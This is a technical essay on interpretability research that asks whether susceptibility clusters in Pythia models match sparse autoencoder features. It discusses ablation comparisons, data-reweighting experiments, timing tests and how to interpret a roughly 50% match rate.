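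Later layers can also counteract the damage from removing an earlier part of the network. Baker and colleagues discuss earlier research on this effect, called self-repair. Some of the researchers who studied it suspect that "repair" is the wrong word, because removing a part puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. This also makes positive results harder to interpret, since an unnatural activation can raise the loss for reasons unrelated to what the feature normally does. Setting the feature's activation to its average instead of zero is a useful check.

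Ji and colleagues found that the eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B are highly redundant. Removing all eight did far more damage than the eight separate removals combined. Over training, changes in the heads' summed sharpness (how strongly the predictions react when a head's weights move) had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of removing single heads, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight.

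A susceptibility also concerns the weights of one component at a time. If several heads can each do the same job alone, varying one head's weights may hardly affect the loss, so the susceptibility may miss that head's role, just as removing heads one at a time does. If both methods then indicate that the head is unimportant, they would be wrong.

The remedy is to remove groups of features as well as single ones, starting with the groups that together match the cluster. The control then has to be a group of the same size and similar total strength, because removing enough features will damage any prediction.

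### Susceptibilities and ablation in a small model

So far, the evidence on whether susceptibilities track causal importance comes from whole components, not features. In their two-layer model, Baker and colleagues zero-ablated one attention head at a time (set its output to zero) and recorded how the loss on each token changed. They compared these changes with the head's susceptibilities to the same tokens, testing one head from each layer on computer code and on generated maths problems. The correlation was negligible in all four combinations.

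Baker and colleagues present this as a check that susceptibilities carry new information. If the correlation had been close to 1, susceptibilities would take a lot of compute to calculate something that ablation gives with very little. They also show a legal text in which repeated sequences stand out in one head's susceptibilities but not in its ablation effects.

A sceptic could conclude the opposite. Ablation measures what the model loses without the head, so if susceptibilities are unrelated to ablation effects, they may have little to do with what the head does.

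The definitions show why a low correlation is compatible with either view. Take a component with a single weight whose trained value is 1, and let $u$ be the distance from that value. Suppose the data have two equally common tokens, with losses

$$\ell_1 = 0.5 + u^2 + u, \qquad \ell_2 = 0.5 + u^2 - u.$$

The average loss is $0.5 + u^2$. Ablation sets the weight to zero, so $u=-1$. This leaves the loss on the first token unchanged and raises the loss on the second by 2. The susceptibility is instead computed with $u$ varying randomly around zero. The two losses differ from the average by $u$ and $-u$, and neither difference covaries with $u^2$ if each value of $u$ is as likely as its negative. Both tokens then have a susceptibility of zero, even though ablation raises the loss on only one of them.

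The same thing happens with many weights. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and the losses are nearly quadratic, then

$$\chi^C_{xy} \approx -\frac{\sigma^4}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\left[H\,(H_{xy}-H)\right], \qquad \text{ablation effect} \approx g_{xy}\cdot a + \tfrac12\, a^T H_{xy}\, a.$$

Here $H$ and $H_{xy}$ are the matrices of second derivatives of the average loss and of the loss on $xy$, $g_{xy}$ is the slope of the loss on $xy$, and $a$ is the change ablation makes to the weights. The slope often dominates the ablation effect, but it cancels out of the susceptibility. The susceptibility also combines curvature in every direction, while ablation involves only one direction. So two methods could have a low correlation across tokens even if both depended on the same mechanism.

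Noise is another possible reason. If two independent estimates of the same susceptibilities had a correlation of 0.25, neither could be expected to have a correlation above $\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$ with any other quantity. The comparison also seems to have used susceptibilities that still included the response all heads share, which Gordon and colleagues remove before clustering. A more relevant check would remove the shared response, average both measurements over each cluster, and test whether the heads that respond most distinctively to a cluster are also the ones the cluster most depends on. Averaging over hundreds of tokens would remove most of the noise.

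There is some agreement when we look across heads instead of across tokens. The induction circuit is the clearest case. Another is the third principal component in the same model, which is linked to closing brackets. Five heads stand out along it, and earlier ablation experiments had identified three of them as helping to match brackets. Baker and colleagues consider this link weaker than the one for induction, and the component accounts for less than 1% of the variance in either layer.

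### A comparison in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues compared the shape of the loss with the effects of ablation more thoroughly. They used interventions to find a bracket circuit of 26 heads and MLP layers. They then estimated a local learning coefficient for each of the model's 144 components and asked whether removing components with higher estimates did more damage.

| Components | Synthetic bracket strings | Brackets in natural text |
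|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 128 attention heads only | 0.51 | −0.18 |

The figures are rank correlations for the fully trained model. On synthetic strings, the two methods agree fairly well about which components matter, with a correlation of 0.64 whether a component's output is replaced with zero or with its average. On natural text, they barely agree. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one, and Ji and colleagues had not established which circuit the model uses on natural text.

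The result also depends on how the noise is scaled. In their main version, Ji and colleagues made the noise on each weight proportional to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When they gave every weight noise of the same absolute size, the correlations rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. Gordon and colleagues' method also treats all weights alike in the term that keeps them near their trained values, which is encouraging for susceptibilities.

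However, the noise in that version had a standard deviation of only 0.001. With Gordon and colleagues' setting of $\gamma = 300$, the same term alone would allow a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{300} \approx 0.058$ if the sampler ran long enough. Ji and colleagues obtained their correlations with a sampler that stayed very close to the trained weights, whereas the standard Langevin settings moved the weights by about three to seven times their typical size. If the samples for Pythia-14M are also that far from the trained weights, a cluster could reflect how damage spreads through the network rather than how the trained network makes predictions.

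These results concern learning coefficients and sharpness (formally, Fisher information), not susceptibilities or token clusters. They make it more plausible that weight-based measurements can track what a component does, at least on a narrow task. But each estimate averages over all the brackets in the sample, so the results don't show that two tokens with similar susceptibilities depend on the same mechanism.

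### Changing the training data

Susceptibilities are supposed to predict how components respond when the data change, so a natural test is to change the data and train again. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this. They start from the relation

$$d\mu = \chi\, dh,$$

where $dh$ lists small changes in the weight given to each token in context, $\chi$ is the table of susceptibilities and $d\mu$ lists the expected responses of the components. To produce a chosen response, one inverts the relation and takes the smallest change in the data that would achieve it, $dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu$, where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse. If the chosen response is one of the table's principal directions over components, the answer is the matching direction over tokens.

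Wang and Murfet applied this to the induction circuit in the same small model that Baker and colleagues had studied, where the second principal direction separates the circuit from the other heads. During training, they multiplied the loss on tokens at the induction end of this direction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and used intermediate values for intermediate tokens. They trained four new models with each setting.

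With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With multipliers of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and became stronger. Models with normal weighting usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

This is good evidence that the direction picks out data the circuit needs, but weaker evidence that susceptibilities were necessary to find those data. The tokens are mostly repeated sequences, and we would expect a model that gets no credit for predicting repeated sequences not to learn to repeat them. A simple text search could have found many of the same tokens, but none of the four settings was based on one.

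The intervention also wasn't perfectly targeted, since suppressing the tokens somewhat changed the susceptibilities for word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Wang and Murfet explain that the direction reflects a balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model.

Their second experiment is more relevant to the difference between a shared pattern and a shared mechanism. They trained transformers to decide whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested, but excluded from the training data all incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model can then get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. Testing it on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned.

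Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in models that count parentheses and models that check nesting, and looked for training strings to which the two responded differently. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end made the nesting solution more complex, in the sense of a higher learning coefficient, but hardly affected the counting solution. When they trained 100 new models with more of these strings, all 100 learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted strings fell from 0.31 to 0.004. Adding a different type of string raised accuracy to about 0.50. These strings were meant to make counting more complex, but they worked by lowering the learning coefficient, mostly for models that check nesting.

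The two rules give the same answers on all the training data, so the susceptibilities must have reflected how the models work, not just what the text looks like or what the models predict. That counts in favour of the method. But these were susceptibilities of whole models to whole strings, and neither experiment involved SAE features.

Someone could give a cluster's tokens more weight during training and check whether the matched feature forms sooner than control features. This would help rule out a shared surface property, provided that other uses of the same tokens kept their normal weight. But only an intervention inside the trained network can distinguish a shared pattern from a shared mechanism. Giving more weight to *United States* during training would probably strengthen every part of the model that deals with the phrase, whether or not those parts work together.

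The approach does have practical uses at a larger scale. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. It had tended to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. After the reweighting, its accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on test questions where the worse answer had the more elaborate style.

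### Does the cluster appear when the feature forms?

Comparing when a cluster and a feature appear during training can test for a shared mechanism without damaging the network. If both reflect one mechanism, they should appear at about the same point. Pythia suits this test because its checkpoints are close together early in training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then come every 1,000 steps until step 143,000.

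The date at which a circuit "forms" depends on what one measures. In Wang and colleagues' plots of the small two-layer model, induction tokens separated from the rest between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the share of those tokens' variance along the second principal component rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Earlier research had found that the model's induction heads developed mostly over the same period, judging by where they attend. But judging by how strongly the heads in the two layers are connected, the circuit had been growing gradually since about step 2,000.

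In the same plots, a set of space tokens had split off from the main body of points by step 9,000, but part of it had rejoined by step 17,500. An analyst who looked only at the first and last checkpoints would miss this. These groups come from UMAP plots, though, and nobody seems to have traced the 510 clusters in Pythia-14M back through training.

Tracing features is harder. If researchers train a separate SAE at each checkpoint, its features may differ from those at the next checkpoint merely because SAE training is unstable. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It reads the activations $h^{(t)}$ of the same token at every checkpoint $t$, computes one strength for each feature, and reconstructs the activations at each checkpoint with a separate set of directions:

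$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_t W_i^{(t)} \cdot h^{(t)} + b_i\right), \qquad \hat h^{(t)} = b^{(t)} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{(t)}.$$

The length of $d_i^{(t)}$ indicates how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint $t$. If a feature's lengths at steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 1, it formed mainly between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strength $f_i$ alone can't show this, because its calculation includes activations from later checkpoints, where the feature already exists. Activations also tend to change in overall size during training, so the lengths need rescaling before comparison.

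For clusters, the analyst could keep the final groups of tokens fixed and use the susceptibilities at each checkpoint to calculate their conductance, which measures how poorly separated they are. A cluster appears when its conductance falls well below that of random groups of the same tokens. Computing susceptibilities is slow, so it would be sensible to use about a dozen checkpoints and a smaller sample.

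If the match reflects one mechanism, the feature and the cluster should appear at about the same time in training. But if the feature only recognises the token *States*, it could exist almost from the start, because even an untrained network has a vector for each token, while the cluster for *United States* would appear only after the model learned the phrase.

But a cluster and a feature can easily appear at similar times in training without sharing a mechanism. Models learn common patterns before rare ones, so a cluster and a feature for the same common phrase would both appear early. Many quantities also change together as the whole model improves. In Ji and colleagues' study, changes in a component's sharpness had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing that component. The correlation was still 0.50 when they used the typical removal effect across all components instead,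 and 0.26 when they used the removal effect of a randomly chosen other component.

A timing test should therefore include mismatched pairs. Each cluster should appear closer in training time to its own feature than to features for other patterns that are equally common in the training data. Repeating the test on training runs with different random seeds would strengthen it. If the cluster appeared 5,000 steps later in one run than in another, a feature from the same mechanism should also appear later in that run.

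The test is most decisive when a cluster and its matched feature appear at different points in training. If the cluster is well separated at step 2,000 but the feature is absent until step 20,000, the feature can't have produced the cluster initially. At most, the model could have switched to a new mechanism later, and removing the feature at several checkpoints would show whether it did.

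## What does a match rate of about half show?

Gordon and colleagues write in their abstract that the 259 matches validate that both methods recover similar structure. In the comparison itself, however, they warn against overinterpreting the match rate and say it doesn't establish a one-to-one correspondence between clusters and features. Their reason is that an SAE describes a token with several features, while the clustering puts it in one group. For example, if a document keeps repeating *She will leave in March*, *March* might end up in a cluster for repeated phrases even though its strongest features concern months.

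The warning is right. The abstract's claim depends on what "similar structure" means. In a weak sense, it means that both methods can detect many of the same patterns in the text, and the comparison supports that. In a stronger sense, it means that both methods divide up the network's behaviour in the same way, so that particular features correspond to particular clusters.

The published list gives less support for the stronger claim. The 259 matches involve only about 200 different features, and five of those features match clusters that have little in common. One of the five is listed as the match for *lot* in *a lot*, the double space between multiple-choice options, and two pieces of cross-reference markup. The five features account for 21 matches, and without those matches the rate would be 46.7%.

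The overall rate also depends on the mix of clusters. In the hand-picked lists, 87% of the fixed-phrase clusters had a match, compared with 17% of the higher-level ones. If a share $p$ of all clusters behaved like the fixed phrases and the rest like the higher-level patterns, the overall rate would be

$$0.87p + 0.17(1-p),$$

which equals 50.8% when $p$ is just under a half. With $p$ at a quarter it would be about 34%, and with $p$ at three quarters about 69%, even though the two methods agreed equally well on each kind of pattern. A different sample of text could therefore have given a very different headline figure.

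### Why a cluster might have no matching feature

The comparison left 251 clusters without a match. There are at least six possible reasons, and each predicts something that the others don't.

| Possible reason | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| The SAE has no feature for the pattern | A linear classifier can identify the cluster from the original activations but not from the SAE's reconstruction |
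| The feature is in an untested layer or an attention output | An SAE trained there has a match |
| Several features share the pattern, or one feature skips some of its tokens | A small group of features covers the cluster on new text, and covers random groups of the same tokens less well |
| Pythia-70M handles the pattern differently from Pythia-14M | SAEs for Pythia-14M regularly have a match, and SAEs trained in the same way for Pythia-70M regularly don't |
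| The cluster is noise or a fragment | It disappears when someone samples the weights again, or it has a match once merged with its neighbours |
| The cluster reflects how the weights respond, with no single direction in the activations behind it | It reappears with new samples, and damage to the relevant components raises its loss, but no linear classifier can identify it from the activations |

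Some failures may come from the matching rule instead. The tokenizer has a single token for 24 spaces in a row, and two clusters consist of that token in tables from medical papers. Neither has a match, although clusters for indents of four and eight spaces do. The network probably has a feature for such a distinctive token, and the match probably fails because the tables repeat the token many times, which makes the 90th-percentile rule hard to pass. Rerunning the test with a fixed threshold would be a sensible first step.

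Few of the 510 clusters seem to be noise, since only two have no usable description. More often, several clusters cover nearly the same pattern. Besides the two clusters of 24 spaces, two cover the *d* in legal citations such as *F.2d* and two cover single digits after a minus sign. None of these six has a match. But many of the matched clusters are near-duplicates too, so merging near-duplicates could raise or lower the match rate.

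The comparison used only three of Pythia-70M's six layers. Testing the others would be easy, because Lan and colleagues worked with SAEs for all six. But the extra matches might not be very informative. Judging by Heap and colleagues' trained models, the first two layers would mainly add matches for individual words and symbols.

### What do autoencoders leave unexplained?

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly. It leaves an error, $e = h - \hat h$, which some researchers call dark matter. If the SAE has no feature for a pattern, information about that pattern should be in this error.

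Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied these errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They used linear regression to split each error into two parts:

$$e = Bh + e_{\text{nonlinear}}.$$

The matrix $B$ gives the best linear prediction of the error from the original activation. This prediction accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. In middle layers, when the number of active features was held fixed, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew. Only the linear part shrank, so Engels and colleagues infer that it contains the features the SAE has not yet learned.

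Suppose an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and the regression predicts half of that, so the nonlinear part is 10%. If a larger dictionary reduces the unexplained variance to 15%, the nonlinear part is still 10%, and further features could remove at most the other 5%.

The nonlinear part also seems to contain fewer ordinary features. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part had higher reconstruction error and less interpretable features.

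The linear part of the error is a transformed copy of the activation, so a classifier might identify a cluster from the error even if the SAE already has a good feature for it. This is why the table compares the original activation with the reconstruction and doesn't use the error alone.

Engels and colleagues also found that larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones. If the unmatched clusters consist of such contexts, a larger dictionary may not help much. One could check this by running the existing SAEs on all 510 clusters and comparing the relative error on matched and unmatched clusters with similar tokens.

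The training text may matter more. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained only on clinical text with general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma model. The specialised ones had smaller errors with less linear structure, which suggests that the general ones had missed features they could have learned. The susceptibility sample contains a lot of specialised text, such as generated maths problems and scientific papers. An SAE trained on a more typical mixture would probably have fewer features for such text.

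But an SAE with a large error doesn't necessarily miss many patterns. *ReSAE* (2026) reports that, on Pythia-1.4B, SAEs that explained less of the variance could preserve the model's predictions better when they replaced several layers at once. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose errors are almost at right angles to the direction in which a small change would most affect the loss. The model predicted text slightly better from this SAE's reconstructions than from the original activations. Susceptibilities depend on the next-token loss, so an SAE of this kind should miss few of the patterns behind the clusters. For more standard SAEs, Engels and colleagues found that both parts of the error made predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

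Missing features therefore probably explain some of the 251 failures, but there is little reason to think they explain most. The SAEs had a match for nearly all the fixed phrases, so they are not generally poor. The failures are concentrated among clusters of different tokens with a shared role, where feature splitting is at least as plausible an explanation as missing features. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the error in the Pythia-70M SAEs is linear, and the evidence from larger models may not apply to them.

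### Patterns that no single feature can cover

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) analyses concepts that occupy a curve or surface in activation space instead of one direction. An SAE can represent such a concept by dividing the curve among several features that each cover a part of it. A few features can also reconstruct the whole curve together, with none specific to any part.

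Months are a possible example. Lan and colleagues cite earlier findings that features for months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Suppose the activation for month $m$ is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right),$$

and a feature fires whenever the activation has a positive component along the feature's direction. A direction in this plane has a positive component for at most six of the twelve months. If all months are equally common, the best single feature has a recall of 0.5, and a cluster of months fails a test that requires 0.8 even though the SAE may represent the circle perfectly.

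This only applies if the months' activations share no direction outside the circle, because a feature could use such a direction to fire on all of them. The published cluster of months and seasons has no match. A circle would explain this, but so would a separate feature for each month. One could tell the two apart by checking whether each feature fires on adjacent months.

A cluster might also have no counterpart in the activations. For example, the tokens in a cluster of repeated sequences may depend on the same attention heads but share no content for an SAE to represent. This would be the most interesting reason for a failed match, because susceptibilities would be revealing something that SAEs can't. It is also the hardest to establish, since it requires ruling out the other explanations.

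### How many features have a cluster?

Gordon and colleagues measured how many clusters have a matching feature, not the reverse. The three SAEs have 98,304 features, so the roughly 200 in the published list are about 0.2% of them. The clustering could never have come close to covering every feature, so this percentage doesn't show that susceptibilities miss the other 99.8% of what SAEs find.

The clusters contain at most about 64% of the sampled tokens, and a feature that fires only on the rest can't have a match. Even if every token belonged to a cluster, the sample could be divided into only about 800 separate clusters of average size, 0.8% of the number of features.

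Features don't have this limit because they can overlap. If 32 features are active on each token in each of the three layers, the sample contains about 75 million pairs of a token and an active feature, compared with fewer than half a million pairs of a token and a cluster.

Many features also shouldn't be expected to have a matching cluster. A feature might fire on every word of a legal document, for example, but the model predicts those words for many different reasons. Other features fire on fewer than 20 of the 780,000 tokens, which is below the minimum cluster size. Neighbouring layers probably contain near-copies of the same feature, so the count of 98,304 overstates the number of distinct patterns.

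A fairer test in this direction would take all the tokens on which a feature fires and calculate their conductance in the susceptibility graph, without using the clusters. Gordon and colleagues used the same calculation to test the Pythia-14M clusters in larger models. If the conductance were 0.3, compared with 0.7 for random sets of the same tokens, the feature's tokens would have similar susceptibilities even if the algorithm had not found them as a cluster. The test should include only features that fire on enough tokens, and it should count near-copies once.

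### When would 50% be strong evidence?

The same match rate can support very different conclusions, depending on how often features match random groups of the same tokens. The percentages in this table are only examples.

| Match rate for clusters | Match rate for random groups of the same tokens | What the result would support |
|---|---|---|
| High (85%) | Much lower (40%) | Both methods distinguish uses of tokens in much the same way |
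| High (85%) | About the same (85%) | The SAE has features for the tokens themselves, and the clusters add nothing |
| Low (50%) | Much lower (10%) | The methods agree on many patterns beyond token identity, and the unmatched clusters need an explanation |
| Low (50%) | About the same (50%) | There is no sign of agreement beyond token identity |

The published rate could belong in either of the bottom two rows. If the baseline were 10%, we would expect 51 matches from token identity, and the other 208 would be strong evidence that the methods share more than token identity. If it were 45%, only about 30 matches would be left over, a gap of about 6 percentage points. That would be barely detectable, because the sampling error on 259 out of 510 is about ±4 points, and more if near-duplicate clusters tend to succeed or fail together. Even with a baseline of 50%, a few individual clusters could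 do much better than their controls.

A low match rate, no higher than the baseline, wouldn't show that the methods disagree. Token identity could account for the matches, while feature splitting could hide other agreement between them.

The comparison needs an upper reference point as well as a baseline, because even two SAEs trained on the same network share only some of their features. An analyst could estimate that upper point by treating the tokens on which each feature of a second SAE fires as a cluster, then running the same matching test on those clusters. If only 60% of them had a match, the 50.8% for susceptibility clusters would be close to the best we could expect, whereas 95% would leave a large gap to explain.

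This reference point would depend on the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more consistent between runs than those that keep a fixed number of features. Weighting features by their importance would also be useful. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features in one test and four times as many unstable ones in another, because unstable features fire less often. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more. Two SAEs may therefore share most of the features that matter for prediction even if many of their other features differ.

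### Two methods or one text?

The best argument for convergence is that the methods use different information about the network. If both group *True* with *False* as answers to maths problems, or *thus* with *therefore*, we can reasonably suspect a common cause in the network.

The clusters and SAE features also agree somewhat on how patterns fit together. Gordon and colleagues found a sequence of clusters that follows an HTML element from the opening bracket through the tag name and attributes to the closing tag. They note that Bricken and colleagues had found a very similar network of SAE features in a one-layer model. In the published list, every step in the sequence has at least one cluster with a match, except the name inside the closing tag. This step depends most on earlier text, because the model has to use the opening tag's name to predict the closing one. But the cluster also mixes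 several tag names, so splitting could explain why it has no match.

Alternatively, both methods may mostly detect simple patterns in the text. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that even their most abstract clusters are fairly low-level. Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why SAEs find interpretable features even in random networks. Language may already be a mixture of many sparse patterns that a random network preserves, or the network may strengthen or create such patterns without any training. Either way, a feature can be easy to interpret without reflecting anything the model has learned.

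Token counts alone can also organise features well. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) grouped GPT-2 features using graphs of the tokens that occur together near strong activations, but a simple histogram of tokens produced purer groups overall. A close match doesn't guarantee a causal role. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), 2 of 22 SAE features each had almost exactly the same direction as the feature it matched, but never fired when that feature was present alone.

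Most of the 259 matches barely help distinguish these explanations. For example, *States* after *United* would almost certainly have a match under either one. Clusters of different tokens with a shared role are more informative, and 3 of the 18 in the published list have a match. Suppose such a cluster has a 5% chance of a match if the methods share only simple text patterns, and a 50% chance if they find the same structure in the network. Three matches out of 18 would then be about 15 times as likely under the text explanation as under convergence. But if feature splitting hides most of the agreement and reduces the 50% to 20%, three matches would be about five times as likely under convergence.

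One of those three matches, for the double space between multiple-choice options, involves the feature that also matches *lot*. If we discount it, the two explanations fit almost equally well, with chances of 5% and 20%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how much the comparison depends on a few clusters and on how often splitting hides a real agreement.

Testing a model trained on something other than language might make it easier to tell the explanations apart. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be sparse in the data the way word meanings are. If susceptibility clusters from a chess model matched SAE features for such concepts, simple patterns in the input would be a much less likely explanation for the match.
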